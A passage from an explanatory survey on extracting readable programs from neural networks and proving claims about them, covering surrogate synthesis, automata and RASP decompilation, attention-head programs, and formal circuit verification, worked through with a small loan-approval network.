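Widening the guarantee to cover full retraining doesn't work either, because two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. When Kostrzewa and Zięba compared independently trained networks on two of the datasets, the largest difference in a single weight was between 0.62 and 0.96. They then used APΔS to search for corrections that would withstand weight changes of that size, and found none in any of the 30 cases.

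## Can a short program describe what the network does?

A surrogate program can describe how the network treats applicants other than A and B, either for all inputs or in a region around one input. A correction covers only what applicant B would need to change, and a sufficient explanation covers only what was enough for applicant A's decision. The usual way to find a surrogate program is syntax-guided synthesis, in which a grammar limits the programs the synthesizer can build.

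### Grammar, specification and checker

For the loan network, a very small grammar might offer three tests, which a program can join with "or":

- income − debt > 0.3
- credit > 0.8
- income − debt + credit > 0.8

The specification requires the program to agree with the network on every applicant. As before, the synthesizer fits a short list of examples, which grows by one counterexample whenever the checker finds a mistake. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that such a search considers candidates in order of size, so it tends to return the simplest program that works.

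Suppose the list starts with applicant A, who got the loan, and applicant B, who didn't:

| Round | Candidate: approve if | Counterexample (income, debt, credit) | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income − debt > 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | credit > 0.8 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | income − debt > 0.3 or credit > 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | any of the three tests holds | none | |

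After round 2, no single test fits all the examples, so the synthesizer moves on to pairs. After round 3, no pair fits either.

The last candidate is correct for every applicant. For any numbers a and b, max(0, a) + max(0, b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. The network's formula is therefore the same as

score = max(−0.3, income − debt − 0.3, credit − 0.8, income − debt + credit − 0.8).

This is positive exactly when at least one of the three tests holds. For a larger network, a verifier would have to check whether the program approves anyone the network rejects, and whether it rejects anyone the network approves.

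*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) achieves this kind of certainty for networks that it trains to act as programs. It extracts a logical formula that provably matches the network on every allowed input, then compares the formula with the intended program in both directions. The comparison produces a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

### A proof or a number of tests

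If the network is too large to verify, or its weights are secret, the checker can only run it on sample inputs. The third candidate shows the risk. It wrongly rejects applicants whose income exceeds their debt by some amount t of at most 0.3 and whose credit lies between 0.8 − t and 0.8. If the features vary independently and uniformly, the share of such applicants is

∫ t(1 − t) dt from 0 to 0.3 = 0.036.

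The program and the network therefore disagree on 3.6% of inputs. The chance that 50 random tests all miss the error is 0.964⁵⁰, or about 16%.

More tests reduce this chance but never to zero. They can support a weaker claim, which computer scientists call probably approximately correct (PAC): with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the program is wrong on less than a share ε of inputs. In round i of the loop, Neider and Ghosh run

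(1/ε) × (i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

random tests, rounded up, and accept the candidate only if it passes all of them. A program with an error rate of ε or more passes that many tests with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to less than δ over all rounds, however long the loop runs. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the third round needs 170 tests, and the faulty candidate would pass them all about 0.2% of the time. With ε = 0.05, the same candidate would count as good enough.

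The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the network, which is the method's main advantage over proof. But the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Among applicants with credit between 0.7 and 0.8, the third candidate is wrong about 21% of the time, so the average error over all applicants would understate the error for a bank that mostly sees applicants in that range.

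Accepting a candidate that fails a few tests requires a larger sample. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extracts small state machines from black-box models of sequences. It uses ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) tests, where ε is here the chance of a wrong verdict and γ is a margin of error. With both at 0.05, that is 600 tests. If a candidate disagrees with the model on at most 30 of them, it agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs, with 95% confidence.

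Neider and Ghosh use their loop mainly for local explanations, where the program only has to be right in a region the user chooses. They first tested it on a decision tree with a known rule for recognising fish from 16 features of an animal. The loop found the rule, that the animal has fins and doesn't breathe, in 0.42 seconds. For neural networks on three standard datasets, the formulas had six or seven comparisons on average and agreed with the network on 69%, 85% and 89% of inputs. All of these runs reached the 300-second limit before a candidate passed its tests, so none of the formulas has the PAC guarantee.

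The synthesizer took at least 96% of that time. Removing the grammar, which required each formula to be a list of "and" conditions joined by "or", made the synthesizer much faster. But the formulas became much longer, and on two of the datasets they were less accurate because they fitted the counterexamples too closely.

### Trading accuracy for length

A user may prefer a short program that is sometimes wrong to a long one that is always right. For the loan network, these are the best programs of each length that use the three tests above:

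| Tests | Approve if | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 56.8% |
| 1 | income − debt + credit > 0.8 | 85.2% |
| 2 | income − debt > 0.3 or credit > 0.8 | 96.4% |
| 3 | any of the three tests holds | 100% |

All four are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other program is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The best single test doesn't appear in the best pair, so adding one test at a time to the current best program wouldn't find all four.

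*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) computes the whole set of best trade-offs between accuracy and readability. Its programs are decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. Accuracy is the share of sampled inputs on which the diagram agrees with the black box. The readability score is higher for diagrams with fewer nodes and with tests that the user prefers.

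The search for a diagram becomes a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which a solver assigns true/false values to the variables in a list of clauses. Hard clauses must hold, while each soft clause earns a weight if it holds, and the solver maximises the total weight. Here the hard clauses describe a valid diagram. There is one soft clause for each sample the diagram should get right, and others for unused nodes and preferred tests.

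Each solution also narrows the search for the next one. No diagram can beat a Pareto-optimal one on both measures, so any other Pareto-optimal diagram must be either more accurate and less readable, or less accurate and more readable. The algorithm searches these two regions separately and divides them again each time it finds a solution, until no regions are left to search. Methods that combine both measures into one score return a single diagram per run and can miss some trade-offs whatever weights the user chooses.

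One example is a monitor that decides when an aircraft can rely on its camera to follow the runway's centre line. The algorithm produced diagrams with 61%, 90% and 94% accuracy and readability scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.71 respectively. The second diagram is four points less accurate than the third, but its rule is much simpler. The aircraft can rely on the camera if it starts within 0.5 metres of the line, or within 2.5 metres in the morning.

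| Black box | Samples | Best trade-offs | Median time to find a diagram | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-proving network, 600 hidden units | 338 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Bank loan network, 1,000 hidden units | 365 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |
| Aircraft monitor (itself a decision tree) | 333 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |

Torfah and colleagues chose these sample sizes for an error margin and a failure probability of 5% each, assuming that some diagram in the allowed class matches the black box exactly. This is doubtful for a seven-node diagram and a network with 1,000 hidden units. Without the assumption, their formula gives about 15,000 samples for the loan network instead of 365, and the MaxSAT problem grows in proportion to the number of samples.

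In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) guarantee only local optimality so that they can handle more features. Their tool, ALPO, first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows many decision trees partly at random and spends more time on promising ones. A satisfiability solver then looks for a better tree within a small window of accuracy and readability around each result. If it finds one, that tree replaces the original and the check repeats. If it proves that none exists, the tree is locally Pareto-optimal, although a much better one may exist outside the window.

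The researchers compared ALPO with the 2021 tool Synplicate, giving each 20 minutes. Synplicate finished on the aircraft monitor and on a small network with four features. On these two, the tree search alone found eight of the 12 best trade-offs. For two networks with six and eight features, Synplicate found nothing, while ALPO returned at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal. The networks were still tiny, with four hidden layers of seven units.

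Both guarantees are much more precise about the samples than about the network. In the aircraft example, the solver improved one tree's accuracy from 91.6% to 91.8%, or about one more sample classified correctly out of roughly 435, but Joshi and colleagues set the statistical margin of error at 25 percentage points.

### Matching the examples exactly

*Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach, using the solver cvc5 to find a program that gives the same answer as the network on every example in a list. The program is not guaranteed to match the network on other inputs.

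For images, the grammar allows only comparisons between two pixels, so the resulting program gives the same answer if the whole picture becomes brighter. With 100 images of the digits 1 and 7, synthesis took 19 seconds on average, and the programs compared about 13 pixels. Ordinary decision trees trained on the same images used 51 pixels but were far quicker to train. Programs built from only 40 images agreed with the network on about 90% of other images, though each run tested only ten.

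On medical records from 768 people, cvc5 usually synthesized a program in less than a second, but the programs grew in proportion to the number of examples. A program that captures a compact rule should eventually stop growing as examples are added, so this suggests that much of each program handled individual cases.

### Programs that imitate a policy

Some of the best-known surrogate programs imitate networks that control something, such as a car or a player in a video game. Reinforcement learning trains such a network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation.

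*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for readable policies for a simulated racing car. Searching directly for a program that earns a high reward is difficult because a small edit can change the reward unpredictably, so the researchers first trained a network and then looked for a program whose actions were close to the network's. A program that imitates the network imperfectly can get into situations that never arise when the network drives, such as heading for a wall. The method therefore runs each new program, records the situations it reaches, and computes the action the network would take in each.

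One program for acceleration used only two of the car's 29 sensors, which measured its position on the track and its engine speed. It aimed for a slightly higher engine speed when the car was almost exactly in the middle of the track. The programs didn't drive as well as the networks, but they drove more smoothly and transferred more easily to unfamiliar tracks.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted decision trees instead. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the network to label the right action in situations that the tree reaches. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, which made the trees about ten times smaller than those from unweighted imitation.

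Small trees are much easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to turn a network of 600 units into a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of the video game Pong. The solver Z3 needed less than five seconds to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there, and it found a starting position from which the tree loses. With a slightly longer paddle, the proof succeeded.

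That proof applies only to the tree and doesn't show whether the network ever loses. This matters if the network stays in control and the tree is supposed to explain it, but not if the tree replaces the network. VIPER's weighting also favours performance over agreement with the network. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy rarely disagrees with the network but earns no reward, while another disagrees far more often and does almost as well as the network. The second policy scores better on VIPER's measure, although it describes the network less accurately.

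The trees are not always readable either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace the path to an action in a large VIPER tree but could not carry out the tree's computations by hand. Recent methods limit size directly. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) extracts a tree from a network and then prunes it, using the number of leaves as a proxy for readability. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, limits their depth to four, although deeper programs can perform better.

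### Language models as programmers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write the programs. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that earlier methods depend on a carefully designed programming language, which limits what they can express. In its method, a language model writes the structure of a controller and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model repeatedly alters and combines programs, as an evolutionary algorithm does. In *Program Distillation* (2026), a language model writes a policy and revises it based on how it performs, and the finished program runs without the model.

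These programs are readable controllers, but they don't explain an existing network. *Program Distillation* calls the language model a teacher, but selects programs by their score in the task rather than by agreement with the teacher's decisions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) instead extracts a decision tree from an existing policy, then gives a language model information from the tree to explain the policy's behaviour in words. Any mistake in the tree can carry over into the explanation.

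A language model can also replace the synthesizer in the original loop, because the checker can test candidates from any source. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) compares language models with cvc5 and runs the models' answers through a grammar check and a verifier. An unreliable model wastes time, but a sound verifier won't certify a wrong program.

### When agreement is not an explanation

Even a program that makes mistakes can contain correct reasons for the network's decisions. The loan program with two tests never approves an applicant whom the network rejects, so passing either test is proven to guarantee the network's approval. Its rejections are less reliable, because the network approves about 6% of the applicants the program rejects. The 96.4% agreement rate doesn't show this difference, but the two verifier queries would.

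A program can also agree closely with the network while using the wrong features. Suppose each applicant's income and credit values are equal throughout the sample. A program that tests income wherever it should test credit would agree with the network on the whole sample. But it would approve an applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.9 and credit 0.2, whom the network rejects. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies a related problem, the use of open language models to explain closed ones, and finds that similar predictions don't imply that both models rely on the same parts of the input.

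A surrogate may also miss what makes a network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear formulas to networks that predict numbers. Some of these formulas matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than linear formulas trained directly on that data. Much of the network's advantage lay in the small differences between its predictions and the formula's.

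Whether it is enough for a program to fit the network's recorded behaviour depends on what the program is for. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) treats a surrogate as a scientific theory and borrows from constructive empiricism, the view that a theory need only fit what can be observed. On that view, a program that fits all recorded behaviour is adequate until a new observation contradicts it. This standard is reasonable for predicting decisions, but it is not enough for claims about how the network reaches them, because very different computations can produce the same outputs. Those claims require comparing the program with the network's internal components. Somani (2026) attempts this for small parts of language models in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*.

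The grammar also determines part of the program before the search begins. The racing programs switch between standard engineering controllers because Verma and colleagues' grammar required that form, so their structure is not evidence that the network drives the same way. For the loan network, the three tests already contained the right combinations of features and the right thresholds.

The grammar that Bjørner and colleagues use for tables can only compare one feature with a constant. No finite number of these comparisons can express "income − debt > 0.3" exactly, so a program has to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase of rectangles. If the program must never approve anyone by mistake, one rectangle covers only half of the applicants who meet the condition, as with the pair of ranges for applicant A. Covering 90% takes nine rectangles, and covering 99% takes 99. A reader of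 the 99-rectangle program might conclude that the network follows a complicated set of rules, when it only subtracts debt from income.

The choice of constants matters too. Bjørner and colleagues' most accurate grammar for the medical data took its thresholds from a decision tree trained on the test data, so its small advantage over the other grammars may not hold for new patients.

Neider and Ghosh prove that their loop always ends if the grammar allows only finitely many programs. It ends either with an accepted program or with the finding that no allowed program fits the examples. In the second case, the network may still have a simple description, since a grammar with one more operation, such as subtraction, might allow it.

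## Can a program be read out of the network's own weights and activations?

A program fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs may compute the same answers in a different way. To find out how the network itself computes them, researchers examine its weights and its activations, the numbers its units output for a given input. This is easy for the loan network because its first hidden unit has a weight of 1 on income and −1 on debt, so it subtracts debt from income. Training usually produces much messier weights, though.

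Most successes so far have been with networks that process sequences, such as strings of letters or bits. Many sequence tasks, such as addition or sorting, have a short program that solves them exactly, whereas nobody knows a short program for recognising a cat.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which is its only record of the sequence so far. In this way it resembles a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next after each symbol. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s by changing state at every 1 and staying in the same state at every 0.

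In the 1990s, researchers extracted automata by dividing the space of hidden states into a grid and treating each cell as one state. This becomes impractical for larger networks, because even with only two intervals per dimension, a hidden state of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ cells.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid the grid by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query:

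- **Membership:** should the automaton accept this string?
- **Equivalence:** is this automaton correct? If not, which string does it get wrong?

The trained network can answer a membership query by classifying the string. An equivalence query is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton, which groups similar hidden states of the network. When the two automata classify a string differently, the network's classification shows which is right. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L\* revises its automaton. If the second automaton is wrong, it has grouped hidden states that behave differently, so the method separates them. The process ends when the two automata classify all strings the same way or time runs out.

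Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. But agreement between the automata doesn't prove that they match the network, since both can make the same mistake. In one test, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

The method usually works well if the network has learned a simple language. It found the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in less than two seconds. For networks trained on random languages that need ten states, the extracted automata agreed with the network on more than 99% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 letters. On the same networks, the grid method hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

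The search for counterexamples also exposes faults that ordinary testing misses. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. However, the method couldn't extract a useful automaton from this network. The last one it completed had 134 states and was little better than guessing on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton.

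### From hidden states to Python

An automaton with numbered states can be correct without showing what the states mean. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to recover that meaning in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), first looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then converts the network's hidden states into bits or whole numbers and searches for short formulas that describe how these values change.

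One of their networks adds two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at a time. Its hidden states form four tight clusters, which is the number of values two bits can have. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching the clusters to the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. If x and y are the current bits, the result is:

output = carry ⊕ x ⊕ y

next carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

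The result of ⊕ is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. This is the column-by-column addition that children learn at school, done in binary.

Hidden states that represent whole numbers lie on a regular grid, but the network may have stretched and shifted it. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5.

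A network can also carry out the same computation with many different sets of weights. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate, the network's outputs don't change. MIPS therefore looks for a simpler equivalent network before it extracts a program. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step had update rules such as "a + b − e − 187", while the one extracted with it stored the last five numbers and added them up.

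MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Language models have improved greatly since that comparison in January 2024, so it shows little about how the two approaches would compare now. The recurrent networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so MIPS failed to extract a correct program from almost half of the networks that had learned their task.

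MIPS failed on some tasks because noise put a few wrong entries in the table it uses to derive formulas. It failed on others because the network stored information as a continuous quantity, for example to track which digit was most frequent. The networks were also very small. Sixteen of the tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81.

Michaud and colleagues then translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. The proof does not cover the network the program came from. A computer could check the network too by running it on all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers, but this soon becomes impossible for longer numbers.

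### Translating a transformer into RASP

Modern language models are instead transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position in the text and update these lists layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's list separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the lists.

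In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language with operations that correspond to these parts. People had used it to write programs and convert them into transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, go in the other direction and recover programs from transformers trained in the usual way. Their version of RASP starts with two variables, the symbol at each position (token) and the position's number (pos), and has four main operations:

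| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | gives a score to each pair of positions | attention scores |
| aggregate | averages a variable over the positions so far, weighted by those scores | attention head |
| element_wise_op | transforms each position separately | MLP |
| project | converts a variable into scores for the possible next symbols | output layer |

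The translation works by multiplying out the transformer's formulas. In the first layer, the list at each position is E·token + P·pos, where the matrices E and P contain trained weights. An attention head scores a pair of positions by combining their two lists through another matrix M:

(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ M (E·token + P·pos)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes one "select" line. The term that compares two tokens uses the matrix EᵀME. Unlike the original weights, this matrix has one row and one column for each symbol, so a person can read it as a table of how strongly each symbol draws on each other symbol.

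Layer normalisation complicates this. Before most steps, the transformer subtracts a list's average from each entry and divides the result by the list's spread. Because the spread depends on the whole list, the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace the spread with a constant. They prove that if this replacement leaves the transformer's outputs unchanged, the RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In practice, they accept the replacement if the altered model matches the original on at least 90% of inputs.

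The exact program is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Attention compares variables in pairs, so the number of lines grows even faster. For a transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

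### Shortening the program

Most of those lines make little difference to the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues cut connections in the model and replace the information they carried with a constant. An optimiser chooses which connections to cut, balancing the number that remain against the change in the model's output. It starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs, then divides only the surviving ones into individual paths, so the method never has to write out all 16 million lines. For the most frequent letter, the programs from both transformers shrink to the same three lines.

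The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with operations from a library, such as "choose the previous position" or "keep only the largest value". It succeeded for 34% of the "select" operations, 30% of the "project" operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. People have to interpret the rest from charts.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if a shortened program matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model produce the same symbol at every position where the model received training.

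One of the shortest programs comes from a transformer trained on brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, the model has to list every symbol that could come next:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | find the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far |
| `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` | convert the shares into a score for each possible next symbol |
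| `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` | pass the scores on unchanged |
| `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` | convert each score into a probability that the symbol can come next |

The program can compute the nesting depth from each token's share of the sequence so far, without counts. Every sequence begins with exactly one start marker, so the marker's share represents a count of one. After the start marker and "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so the depth is 1. Another opening bracket can follow if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

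These three rules don't appear in the program. Its second line still runs a small neural network, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from the outputs it gave for sample inputs.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work only for models that could handle the longer sequences, since a model with a simple general algorithm should not depend on length. The table shows the results for the best model on each task:

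| Tasks | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a general model were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and checking whether the number of 1s is even.

The failures may have arisen because the programs had to reproduce the models' erratic answers on long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. Three could then do without layer normalisation, but the other three still couldn't. Evidently a model can give perfect or nearly perfect answers through a computation that has no short program in this language, or at least none that this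 method finds.

A failed decompilation does not prove that the model lacks a simple algorithm. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, because that model depended on layer normalisation. The link between successful decompilation and good performance on longer inputs isn't strict either. Of ten models trained on one task from different random starting weights, none handled longer inputs well, yet two could be decompiled.

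Making a program more readable can make it less accurate. Adding the library operations reduced one program's match with its model from 92% of inputs to 80%, and another's from 94% to 86%. These are exceptions, since the average after all steps was 95%, but both of the more readable versions fall below the 90% threshold.

These transformers each had at most four layers and performed a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They find it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks. For example, one of their recovered programs copies a string by finding where the current symbol occurred before and outputting the symbol that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads that do the same in large language models.

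### Python programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) studies real language models but explains only their attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on. Hayes and colleagues look for a Python function that predicts these weights from the text alone.

They recorded the attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote candidate functions. They scored the candidates, showed the language model where its best one had done well and badly, and asked for one revision. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every attention head in four models, for about $150.

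The score is the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights B:

overlap = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to one word and 20% to another, and the program gives 100% to the first word. The overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

Mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, using the best available program for each head. The paper's appendix gives lower figures of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. The programs were a much worse fit for BERT, an older model whose heads can also draw on later words.

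For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. The language model was also often poor at explaining the head it was given, as the programs written specifically for each head had an average overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. Much of the final score therefore came from searching the whole collection of programs afterwards.

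High overlap can also be uninformative. Many heads give most of their weight to the first token of the text, apparently as a default when there is nothing useful to retrieve. If a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, a program that always chooses that token has an overlap of 82%. But the program leaves out the remaining 10%, which may be the part that affects the model's answers.

### Replacing heads with programs

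To test whether the programs capture what matters, Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention weights of the models' heads with those produced by the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They left the rest of each head in place, so a program determines which positions the head draws on but not what information it takes from them.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. They compared this with two controls:

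- **A program of the wrong type.** Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after they replaced only 5–10% of the heads.
- **No head at all.** Deleting heads did more damage than replacing them in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

The wrong programs show that bad weights can greatly harm performance, but deleting the head is a stricter comparison. If a model works equally well without a head, its performance can't show whether the program for that head is right.

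This problem is worse on the six sets of multiple-choice questions that Hayes and colleagues also used. The models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced, and the paper concludes that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. For these two models, the question scores are therefore weak evidence about the programs in that range. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because there the programs preserved some predictive ability that deletion removed.

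### More than one program can fit

Even a program that passes such tests may not be the only possible description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to identify it.

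Researchers built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The researchers made 100 variants of each design, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their activations. They considered two designs alike if a linear formula could convert one design's activations into the other's as easily as into those of its own variants. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and was 0.01 between sorting and counting designs.

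Activations can therefore distinguish algorithms that give nearly identical answers, which comparing outputs can't do reliably. Sun and Toneva suggest using this to explain a small network and carry the explanation over to a larger one. But the measure doesn't identify the algorithm, so someone still has to explain the small network.

### Extract the program, then verify it

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, who also worked on MIPS, and Steve Omohundro propose extraction as a route to safe AI. They would train a neural network to do a task, use automated tools to turn what it learned into ordinary code, prove that the code meets a safety specification, and then run the code instead of the network.

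The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require perfect extraction. The proof is about the program that runs, as with Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Pong, so an extraction mistake may make the code less capable but can't invalidate the proof. The tools that extract the code and find the proof can also be unreliable, as long as a sound checker confirms the proof.

AI has made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software, but extracting programs from networks hasn't advanced as much. The complete programs recovered so far come from small networks that perform one well-defined task, and the programs for language models cover only part of what attention heads do. Much of a large model's ability may have no compact description. A program that stored millions of facts and exceptions would be nearly as hard to understand as the network, although a verifier might still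 prove some narrow property of it.

Critics also doubt that the required specifications can exist. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model precisely. For example, "do no harm" has no exact specification, unlike an addition program. This is a strong objection to proving that a general-purpose AI system is safe. It is weaker for a component with a narrow job, such as checking a password before releasing a file, because people can specify that job exactly.

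The argument loses its main advantage if the network stays in use and the program only explains it. A program that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs could be provably safe while the network is unsafe on the other 10%. Guaranteeing that the network is safe then requires a proof about the network's own components, or a proven limit on how much its behavior can differ from the program's.

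## Can a claim about the network's inner workings be proved?

A claim about a network's components needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove it. Most such claims are about circuits. In the loan network, someone might claim that the first hidden unit alone accounts for applicant B's score of −0.2, which would make {first unit} a circuit for B's rejection.

Researchers usually test a circuit by patching. They replace the outputs of all the other components with substitute values and see whether the network's output changes. The substitute can be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a different input. If we patch the second unit to zero, the loan network becomes

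circuit score = max(0, income − debt) − 0.3.

The circuit's score for B is still −0.2, because the second unit is off for B. But this result covers only one applicant. If B's credit were 0.6 rather than 0.3, the second unit would add 0.1 to the network's score and nothing to the circuit's.

### Agreement over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace such tests with proofs. Their first guarantee keeps the patches constant and lets the input vary. If f_G is the output of the full network and f_C that of the circuit, then

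|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where δ is the largest difference the user will tolerate.

Verifiers normally take one network, so the researchers join two into one. One half is the full network, and the other is a copy with the patches built in. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier α,β-CROWN looks for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. In the loan example, the outputs differ by max(0, credit − 0.5). If each of B's features can change by up to 0.2, credit never exceeds 0.5 and the outputs are always equal. If each can change by up to 0.3, the difference can reach 0.1.

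The second guarantee keeps the input constant and lets the patches vary. Zero is an arbitrary patch, and some components may never output it in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore require the circuit to work with every combination of patches that some input in the region produces. In this joined network, the full half runs on an altered input, and the circuit half runs on the original input with the full half's activations as patches. The verifier checks that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's original output.

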